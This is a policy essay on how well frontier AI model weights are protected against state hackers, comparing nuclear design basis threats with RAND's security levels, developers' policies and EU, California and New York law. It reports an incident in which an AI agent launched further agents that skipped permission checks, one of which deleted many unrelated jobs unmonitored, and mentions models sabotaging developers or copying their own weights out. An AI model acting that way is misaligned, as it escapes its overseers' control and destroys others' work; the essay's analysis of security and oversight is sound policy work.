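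But the reply is only a reason not to expect operators to defeat an army, and a plant could still have nets against small drones and fuel for a longer power cut. Leonhard Birnbaum, chief executive of the German energy company E.ON, said in September 2026 that operators must assume some attacks will succeed. His advice matters more for nuclear plants, because a reactor is harder to replace than E.ON's substations and preparation determines whether a successful attack releases radiation.

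Above all, Lyman wants independent tests of whether operators can stop the attacks they are supposed to stop. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 American plants then operating. Mock attackers achieved their objective at 27 of those 57, even though the operators had strengthened security in advance. In recent years about 5 to 10% of plants have failed each year. The two figures may not be comparable, since the NRC redesigned the exercises in between, but they suggest that guards improved under regular outside testing. The commissioners voted to end NRC-led exercises, an option that, according to Lyman, their own staff had not presented to them. Lyman also reports that the agency has cut the resources for some routine security inspections by more than half.

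Lyman calls the decision on exercises legally dubious, because Congress passed a law in 2005 requiring the NRC to run them. NRC observers could still object to an easy test, but they will see only the attacks the operator chooses to stage.

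## How well are frontier model weights protected against states?

AI developers have no official design basis threat (DBT) to test their security against. Most discussions of how well they protect model weights instead use a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third level, which should stop criminals and disloyal employees. Only the fourth and fifth levels are meant to stop attacks by capable states.

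### Five classes of attack

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It sorted attacks into five classes by the attacker's money, skills, staff and existing access. Each security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against the class with the same number. RAND also listed the minimum measures it would expect at each level, including the number of independent security layers an attacker should have to get through.

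| Level | What it should withstand | Examples of attackers | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, or experienced hackers who attack at random | None specified |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual hackers, or capable groups making a moderate effort | None specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
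| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same states, with far more effort against a few targets | 8 |

The classes describe operations, so one government can appear in more than one of them. RAND thought the leading cyber powers could each carry out more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, but it expected only a handful of SL5-class ones. A developer therefore needs SL5 only if a very capable state makes the developer's weights one of its highest-priority targets.

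Even SL5 would not make the weights safe. RAND says a system at each of the four lower levels "can likely thwart" the attacks that level is meant to stop, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the attacks SL5 is meant to stop.

RAND identified 38 ways to attack model weights, in nine groups. Four are familiar from ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords and other credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing that system. The other five are attacks specific to AI; eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks; physical access; tampering with suppliers; and recruiting or blackmailing people. The physical group includes an armed break-in and a military takeover. The AI group includes distillation, which means training another model on the target model's outputs without accessing its weights.

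Strong defenses against one group of attacks do not make up for weak defenses against another. A developer with excellent software security can still lose its weights if an attacker bribes an engineer or finds a copy the developer forgot to protect.

The experts also scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. They judged eight of the 38 likely to be feasible only for states. A company could therefore defend well against every attacker it has detected and still have no defence against those eight.

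The upper levels rest on weaker evidence than the lower ones. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed about the basics of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND took a position between these views and said that its lists were not a complete standard. A developer that implements every SL4 measure has followed informed advice, but nobody has shown that those measures would keep a state out.

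In July, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extended the scale to the methods and know-how that make models better, and it lists 44 ways of stealing them. These secrets are harder to protect than weights because they are spread over code, documents and people's memories, and a short conversation can give some of them away. That month's agenda for a workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards institute, included a RAND talk on an "SL3 Standard", so RAND may be turning that level into something auditors can check.

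### Where the developers are now

The Financial Times reported the ratings on 4 December 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters said it could not independently verify the report, which Hindustan Times also covered in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026).

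Anthropic disputes the assessments, saying RAND made them without access to the company's internal systems. This is a real weakness, but the rating may be too high just as easily as too low, since outsiders can miss a badly configured server or a forgotten copy of the weights as well as a defence that the company keeps quiet about.

Anthropic's own statements also make it unlikely that the rating is far too low. As Faisal notes, the company wrote in an August risk report that its security for its more capable models was not good enough, and that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws. SL3 should cover insiders, so a rating just below it roughly fits that description. Anthropic and its critics seem to disagree more about how the reviewers worked than about whether a capable state could get in.

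There is much less evidence about other developers. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer meets the bar, but it presumably knows little about its rivals' defences and would look better if those defences were no stronger than its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at frontier AI organisations does not reach SL5, which is an easier criticism to support. Neither source supports a rating for Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

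In an undated talk, *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected developers to keep them only in data centres in future. RAND's list for SL2 already calls for keeping weights only on servers, so any developer that still allowed them on researchers' machines would not meet SL2, a level that isn't meant to stop even organised criminals.

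Outside testers have also got further into a developer's systems than the developer wanted. In September 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during security testing, with help from Anthropic's model Claude, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Access to code doesn't necessarily give access to weights, which a developer may guard separately, but an intruder can use code to work out where to look next.

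*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, judges that the data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Many will be outside the West, where the paper considers them especially vulnerable.

### Theft, attempted theft and suspicion

No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole the weights of a frontier model. The leaks RAND counted involved a Meta model that spread online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. RAND did not attribute either leak to a foreign state, so they provide little evidence about state espionage.

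Hackers have stolen other secrets from companies that also build AI. RAND cites Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign that compromised trade secrets at Google and other leading American companies, and the theft of Microsoft source code by the hacking group Lapsus$. Hackers who can steal a company's source code could presumably steal its weights too, though weights are much larger files, so their transfer out of the network is easier to notice.

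There is little public evidence of attempts to steal model weights. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (November 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from American intelligence agencies because foreign spies were targeting them. The chief executive of Strider, an intelligence company, said that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. The hiring suggests that the developers take the threat seriously. But spies can target a company without trying to copy its weights, and Strider has a commercial interest in the subject.

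The rest is inference from states' motive and ability. The motive is strong, since weights are very expensive to produce but cheap to run. On ability, AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report that American officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. If that is right, a developer below SL4 should not expect to be harder to breach than those agencies, though the report doesn't show that the same hackers went after a developer.

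The lack of a confirmed theft is probably not very reassuring. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the public never hears about the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they know of, and skilled intruders often go unnoticed for years. A state that had copied a model would also have strong reason to keep its use secret. But the lack of a confirmed theft isn't evidence that one happened, since there would also be none to confirm if no model had been stolen.

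### The time and cost of SL5

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible". Some of the equipment it required did not exist, and parts of the work could take years. RAND left out measures that would need new scientific research, so it regarded SL5 mainly as an engineering problem. It still thought developers would probably need help from the national security community.

The most specific timetable comes from the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry non-profit formed in March 2025. It wants frontier AI infrastructure to be able to reach security against nation states by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the group also wants American developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so. Both timelines are goals, and the three to six months start only once the preparatory work is finished. The institute thinks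 that, without a change of course, SL5 will probably arrive after AI systems have begun to automate AI research, which is when the task force considers it most necessary.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart et al., 2026), a first draft of the requirements, set out ten families of controls in May and noted where government involvement might ultimately be necessary. The IFP, a science and technology policy think tank, lists five areas that need work: hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations. Securing the software alone is a huge task, because leading developers may have up to billions of lines of code.

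Nobody appears to have published a dollar estimate of what SL5 would cost a developer. The $1 billion figure in the SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model* is the attacker's maximum budget, for an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with skills years ahead of the public state of the art. A state might need to spend far less than that on any one target, because it can reuse tools and access it has already paid for.

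Waiting is likely to make security more expensive. IAPS says that security features are simpler and cheaper to include when a data centre is built, and that some are nearly impossible to add later. American operators raised their spending on physical assets by 40% between 2022 and 2024 and plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres. If those buildings lack the features that SL5 needs, developers may have to rebuild parts of them or go without those features.

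The larger drawback may be slower research. Under RAND's SL5 list, weights that are not serving customers stay on a network with no outside connection. A supervisor accompanies anyone who enters the room where they are kept, and nobody can carry large amounts of data out. Engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to diagnose a fault, even one that has stopped an important service. A researcher who now tries an idea on the model from a desk and sees the result the same afternoon might have to wait for a place in that room.

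Some of RAND's experts also wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to the low tens, but others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The dispute partly depends on what counts as access. Researchers can run experiments through software that returns results without letting anyone copy the weights, and RAND thinks such interfaces could greatly reduce the productivity lost by restricting access. They would help less with work that requires direct changes to the model.

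Training could become slower. Developers may want to spread one training run over several distant sites because a single site may not have enough power or chips. The SL5 Task Force does not know whether anyone can secure the long-distance connections against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If nobody can, developers would have to carry data between sites on physical media, which could rule out multi-site training. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, adds that normal monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data in AI work, and that shutting machines down to contain an intruder wastes expensive computing time.

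None of these sources estimates the delay, and RAND's experts differed widely about the cost of the strictest measures. A developer that adopted them alone would be delayed while its rivals carried on, so it has a reason to wait even if it agrees with every item on the list. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser and one of the experts RAND consulted in 2024, told the Financial Times that developers could do much more and should be required to.

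### State-level hacking for $50

RAND's classes assume that some attacks need skills that only states have, and AI models are beginning to supply those skills. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network simulated by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute then built harder simulations in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Experts spent five months building it and expected it to hold for some time, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

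OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the network had stronger security controls than the April network and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The models had to find one without human help.

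The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders matters a great deal because a barrier, like the steel door at a nuclear site, mostly serves to delay an intruder until somebody can respond. A developer's security team might notice an intruder within those five hours and remove it.

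The institute also switched off the safeguards that stop the models from helping with hacking. The public versions keep those safeguards, so they would be less useful to a criminal. But anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards and would then have roughly the model the institute tested, which they could use to steal more.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware for *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". RAND's SL5 attackers would presumably work at that level or above.

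The advance still weakens the distinction between SL3 and SL4. RAND wanted four layers of security at SL4 partly because states have large stocks of zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, among other things, the model can find and exploit such flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. After early tests of Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that rating. A criminal gang with such a model would have one of the advantages RAND expected only states to have. A developer could then carry out every SL3 measure on the 2024 list and still not be safe from the criminals SL3 is meant to stop.

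A gang using AI still lacks some of what a state has. It can't place an agent on a developer's staff, intercept a shipment of servers, or draw on a network of informants built over decades. Developers can also use the same models to find flaws in their own systems first, and they know those systems better than any intruder does.

By late 2026, attackers had made little use of the new abilities. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*), but the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses faster and more cheaply. The tool the NCSC saw most was Artex, which also appears in the report on the breached American agencies. If that report is right, hackers working for a major power got into sensitive government networks with a tool that ordinary criminals also use.

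Criminals may soon have stronger models. They often rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2025 tests, these trailed the best models on hacking by 6 to 10 months. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a smaller gap in 2026, but cautions that open models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

The most capable states already had the skills, so AI models mainly help them run more operations. If a top-priority operation needs hundreds of rare experts, even a major power can run only a few at a time. If models took over much of that work, a state could run such operations against more targets, and governments that have never had such experts could begin to attempt them.

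## Which attackers must developers protect against?

AI developers largely decide for themselves which attackers they must be able to stop. The EU and California require the biggest developers to write a security plan and follow it, but neither expressly requires the plan to cover a foreign state's best hackers. Anthropic, which has described its choice in some detail, leaves those hackers out. If Anthropic ran a nuclear site, the state would be mainly responsible for protecting it against the attackers Anthropic left out. No government appears to have accepted that responsibility for model weights.

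### Where Anthropic draws the line

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on the security of the company's model weights. According to a security blog's reading of the report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's present protections should stop criminal hackers, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that break in with a new chain of zero-days. Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. They differ from RAND's similarly named SL3, which should withstand insiders.

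The appendix lists ten controls. Two people have to approve any access to the weights, for example, and a limit on outgoing data makes it slow to copy such large files out of the network. Computers run only approved software, and staff with powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. The public version omits caveats that Anthropic attached to six of the controls, and readers can't tell which six. Anthropic (2026) also lists measures it was planning in October 2024, including fake model weights to lure intruders and sweeps for listening devices.

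Like a DBT, Anthropic's line depends more on what attackers can do than on who they are. Under the list it adopted in October 2024, ASL-3 had to withstand state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It therefore had to stop a government that sent the same malicious email to thousands of companies, but did not have to stop an operation that the same government designed specifically for Anthropic.

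Anthropic's treatment of insiders is less like a DBT. The American DBT includes insiders who actively help the attackers, whereas Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders", the ones who could do the most harm. Critics have objected that this term may also cover hundreds of people outside the company who could get at the weights, which would make the exclusion much larger than it sounds.

Two incidents show how many people and programs have some kind of inside access. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody accessed any weights. Using a model through a stolen key is much less serious than copying it, but the contractors got this access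 without being Anthropic employees.

The other incident involved AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. An Anthropic employee gave one an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. It started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring these agents and found out only because of the deletions. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. A company that can miss this would presumably have trouble catching a careful human spy.

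### How the exclusion changed

Anthropic's commitments come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first issued in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public promise to hold back dangerous models until safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The October 2024 version specified which attackers were in and out of scope. The only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated" ones compromised by a state.

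On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state from the attackers its ASL-3 standard covers. The change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first put it into effect, with the release of Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). A nuclear operator can ask for a lower DBT, but a state authority decides whether to grant it.

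Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). ASL-3 deals partly with models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic worried mainly that large numbers of people would get access to a model without safeguards. It thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's refusals, than through theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not add much to that risk. ASL-3 also deals with AI that automates AI research. There, Anthropic worried that a model would sabotage the company from inside, which requires no theft.

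The policy gave a similar reason for leaving out states that specifically target Anthropic. Further tests were supposed to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those states' ability to do harm. A model that can teach an undergraduate is of little use to a government with its own weapons scientists.

This resembles the screening step in the IAEA's procedure for deriving a DBT. The argument is sound for amateur weapon-makers, but the result depends on which consequences Anthropic chooses to list. Offensive hacking has no threshold in the policy and no chapter in the August report, even though it is the biggest single cause of changes in that report, according to ai.rud.is. A state might steal the weights to gain that ability or to catch up with American developers, and the 2025 reasons cover neither case.

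Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, it had promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. That policy also required a higher standard, ASL-4, to protect the weights of some future models against states. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two kinds of model. The first could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and the second could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

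Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations on its own. For the weapons models, it plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that automate research, it promises to finish ambitious research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers, and to keep logs of all critical development work so that AI can search them for security threats and suspicious insiders. These steps are useful, but they don't commit Anthropic to stopping attacks by states.

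So the exclusion remains, although the original reason for it no longer applies. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models did not warrant protection against these attackers. By August 2026 it was admitting that its security was not good enough, though Faisal reports that the company was investing heavily in improving it.

### Why a developer would leave states out

Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer pauses development to improve its security while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. When it announced the February rewrite, Anthropic also cited slow government action and RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 was not yet possible.

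It expects the problem to get worse, for three reasons that ai.rud.is finds plausible. First, developers are adding computing power from many providers, some with weaker security than others. Second, AI is making attackers more capable faster than defenders are improving. Third, every other way of getting at a model's abilities is becoming harder, because developers check customers more strictly and try to prevent distillation. This makes stealing the weights more attractive, so a developer that blocks distillation may have to guard its weights better.

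RAND's judgment is a stronger reason to exempt developers from protecting against the most determined state operations (SL5) than against ordinary ones (SL4). The competition argument is about what a developer would lose by defending itself, rather than whether it could. The NRC is not allowed to consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate, but no such rule applies to developers.

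If every developer had to meet the same standard, the argument would largely disappear, and Anthropic more or less agrees. It thinks the best way to carry out its recommendations is for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough. Until then, it promises to delay a model that automates AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors have made a good case for safety and it has not yet matched them. To apply either promise, Anthropic would need to know a lot about rivals' unreleased models, and it admits in its policy that it often won't have enough information.

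Under the recommendation, a developer should defend against the strongest plausible attackers "not bound by" a credible safety regime, and those who are bound by one need not treat each other as threats. A rival country could therefore stop counting as a threat by joining the regime, which would be unusual in a DBT. Anthropic's concern is catastrophe, and a country that handles its models safely may be less likely to cause one with a stolen model. But the IAEA urges caution about excluding capable adversaries because of their intentions, and countries that sign the same treaties routinely spy on each other.

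### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended security at about SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyber attacks or weapons of mass destruction. For models that speed up or automate AI research, it recommended SL3 or SL4, depending on how much of the work they could do. SL4 in effect covers state hackers, but the framework recommends it only for the most advanced models. Google DeepMind made the same reservation as Anthropic, describing such measures as recommendations for the industry collectively, since they would do society much less good if other developers left equally capable models exposed.

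The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework took a third approach. For models that reach its "High" level of capability, it listed the types of security controls it would use, such as layered defences, restricted access and audits by outside firms. Unlike Anthropic's policy, it did not list excluded attackers. OpenAI's position is harder to criticise only because it is less clear than Anthropic's exclusion, which has attracted attention partly because Anthropic wrote it down.

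### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to requiring developers to specify which attackers they protect against. Its AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

A company that signs must write a "Security Goal" specifying which attackers its defences should stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". An earlier draft set a minimum of RAND's SL3, but the final text sets no level. It also does not name states as attackers, but a developer that recruits from intelligence agencies because foreign spies are targeting it would struggle to argue that it does not expect state attackers.

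The Code also doesn't limit "insiders" to unsophisticated ones, and it counts a model that copies its own weights out of the company as an insider threat. Anthropic's exclusion is hard to reconcile with this. But the company says it handles legal requirements in separate documents when they differ from its own policy, so its goal for Europe may be broader. The Commission can check, since the Act scheduled its power to fine these developers to begin in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

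California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against "internal or external parties". The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law does not set a level of security. A developer must also report serious incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer might therefore never have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a model and used it for espionage.

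New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 called for safeguards against unauthorised access "including by sophisticated actors", which is about as close as any of these laws came to mentioning nation-states. The governor signed the Act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that bring it closer to California's law. It should take effect on 1 January 2027.

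No federal rule appears to specify which attackers American developers in general must stop. An executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report how they protected their weights, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That same month the Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but announced in May that it would rescind them. In the defence authorisation law for 2026, Congress instructed the Pentagon to draw up security requirements for the AI it buys. Those requirements would bind developers that supply the Pentagon, much as the Department of Energy's DBT binds contractors at its sites.

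| Arrangement | Who sets the threat | Attackers or level | Who tests protection | Who is assigned stronger attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear DBT | State | Adversaries described in the DBT | Operator and regulator | State |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies | Anthropic and testers it chooses | Nobody |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Google DeepMind | About SL2 to SL4, depending on the model | Mainly Google DeepMind | Nobody |
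| OpenAI's framework (2025) | OpenAI | Lists controls instead | OpenAI and auditors it chooses | Nobody |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer, within limits | Non-state outsiders, insiders, "other expected" attackers | Developer and outside reviewers; Commission supervises | Nobody |
| California, SB 53 | Developer | "Internal or external parties" | No security test required | Nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | Close to California's after the amendments | No security test required | Nobody |

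### Who checks, and who takes the rest

Outside checks on Anthropic's choice are weak. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk report is adequate. A third party reviews the company about once a year, but only to check whether it followed its procedures. An outside review of a risk report is required only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

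The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of Anthropic's board, can also ask for a review. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the Trust had not done so for the August report. At least 200 employees see the report's full text. The full American design basis threat is secret too, but a regulator sees it and can order the operator to do more.

thezvi also expects any leading developer to change its threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses the line in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic changed its policy four times between the rewrite in February and July 2026. Many of these changes were minor, and one gave the trust more power. But a company that can redraw the line whenever its board agrees is in a very different position from an operator that has to meet someone else's.

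The last column of the table shows the biggest difference from the nuclear arrangement. An attacker left out of a DBT becomes mainly the state's job, but when a developer leaves one out, no one else becomes responsible for it. Anthropic has not made the FBI or the Pentagon responsible for stopping foreign intelligence services, because it has no authority to do so and neither agency has publicly agreed to take on the job. The attackers that developers exclude are in much the same position as the rebel army under the IAEA's 2009 guide, except that the guide put the most extreme attackers in that position, while developers exclude the ones most likely to want the weights.

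"Nobody" needs some qualification. Governments hunt foreign spies whether or not a developer's policy mentions them, and they can help developers in other ways. Many ASL-3 controls would also slow a state down. Anthropic can fairly reply that admitting the gap is better than claiming protection it doesn't have, and ai.rud.is gives it credit for admitting it. But when the NRC left hijacked aircraft to other agencies, it at least had to tell a court why it believed those agencies were dealing with them. No one has to give a similar explanation for model weights.

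Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, the former security official who wants the law to demand more, sees a mismatch between what developers say about the risks and what they spend on security. Anthropic has also proposed legislation, with transparency provisions that would require developers to publish and follow a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, and quickly report critical safety incidents to the government. These rules would make it easier to see when a developer excludes some attackers from those it protects against, but a government could enforce them all without deciding who must stop an attack by a state.

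Suppose a foreign intelligence service pays one of a developer's engineers to copy a model's weights. If the developer's published framework excludes insiders working for a state, the developer could lose the weights and still have followed its framework, which is the main thing California's law requires. The EU could ask the developer why its Security Goal did not cover the engineer. Neither California nor the EU would have made anyone else responsible for stopping the intelligence service.

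## What can governments do that AI developers cannot?

A developer might on its own catch and dismiss an engineer bribed by a foreign officer, but only a state can tap the officer's phone, arrest either man, or punish the officer's government for the operation. States also have several other powers that could protect model weights.

| Power | How it could protect model weights | What holds a company back |
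|---|---|---|
| Secret intelligence | Warns a developer that an attack is coming or has begun | Hacking or wiretapping the attackers would be a crime |
| Clearances and vetting | Keeps people with hidden foreign ties away from the weights | It cannot search intelligence files |
| Counter-espionage | Exposes the officer who is recruiting an employee | It sees little beyond its own staff and computers |
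| Arrest and prosecution | Locks up thieves and discourages others | It can only dismiss or sue them |
| Sanctions and export controls | Make a stolen model harder to run or sell | It can only turn away its own customers |
| Disruption of hackers' systems | Takes away the machines that attacks pass through | Those machines usually belong to somebody else |
| Diplomatic and military threats | Give a foreign government a reason to hold back | It has nothing comparable to threaten |

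### Finding the spy first

Government intelligence agencies can warn developers of an attack before it happens. If an agency learns that foreign hackers have found a flaw in a program that a developer uses, it can tell the developer, who can switch the program off before the hackers attack. Similarly, police with advance warning can be waiting at a reactor's gate. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith told the House Intelligence Committee that developers face states with "capabilities and intelligence that no private company can match".

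The FBI sometimes warns organisations about a break-in before they have noticed it. In its cyber strategy, the FBI promises automated systems that would pass on threat information in hours instead of days, and eventually in minutes. Speed matters because the fastest AI model in the AI Security Institute's test took just over five hours to compromise a hardened network. An agency may also withhold a warning that would reveal how it got the information.

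Vetting could stop some insiders before they have access. A company can check an applicant's employment history and criminal record, but only an intelligence agency can compare the applicant's contacts with its files on foreign spies. Requiring formal clearances would exclude many AI researchers, because foreign citizens generally cannot hold an American one. Lighter government checks might exclude fewer.

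Agencies can also act against the recruiters. According to the Justice Department, the FBI seized the websites of fake consulting companies that suspected Chinese agents used to approach current and former holders of security clearances. Spies could approach an AI engineer in the same way, and the developer would not see the exchange if the engineer replied from a home computer.

Former officials told Congress that American counter-espionage has been slow to cover AI developers, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that counterterrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American companies. The White House has told security agencies to help protect advanced AI. But it has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the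 one for quantum computing, where executive orders give the FBI and the intelligence agencies specific tasks.

### Punishing thieves and their customers

According to Feith, Leon Ding, a Google engineer, stole over 2,000 pages of the company's AI secrets while secretly setting up his own firm in China. Prosecutors indicted him in 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The conviction may deter other employees who live in the United States, but it came long after the documents had left Google.

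Prosecution does less to deter a hacker in Beijing. The FBI concedes that some countries shelter hackers from its immediate reach, so it also counts seized money and dismantled systems as successes. But hackers occasionally travel to countries that will arrest them. Italy arrested Xu Zewei, an alleged member of the Chinese hacking group Silk Typhoon, while he was on holiday in Milan, and has extradited him to the United States, according to Uren's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026). The charges include 2021 attacks on Microsoft's email software.

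Breaking up the hackers' networks can have a quicker effect. In April 2026, Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, and its foreign counterparts warned that most hackers linked to China now hide behind networks of hijacked home routers and similar devices. A company that broke into those routers to stop an attack would be hacking innocent people. American agencies can break into them with a court's permission, and in 2024 they took down the Raptor Train network, which had more than 60,000 devices at its peak. Hackers constantly build replacements, and Uren rates the American record on takedowns as only "half decent".

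Governments can also punish companies that profit from theft, but developers can't count on this protection because a government may trade it away for something else it wants from the companies' home country. In June 2026 an American interagency panel approved adding the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). A House bill on stealing AI abilities would require a public list of those responsible and would allow, but not require, the president to sanction them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends this discretion because a president can offer to withhold sanctions in return for better behaviour.

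Diplomacy has had little visible effect. After the United States sent Beijing a formal complaint in April about the copying of American models, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander". A military response to the theft of a model seems unlikely, since the major powers constantly spy on one another and rarely fight over it.

Export controls could limit the harm even after a theft, because a thief needs chips to run the model. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Feith cites an estimate that China's Huawei may produce only one or two per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States this year. A shortage on that scale would make it hard to offer a stolen model to millions of customers, but it would do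 much less to stop an intelligence service from running a few copies for its own hackers.

### The September advisory

The fullest public example of American agencies helping developers is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, and CISA helps defend civilian networks.

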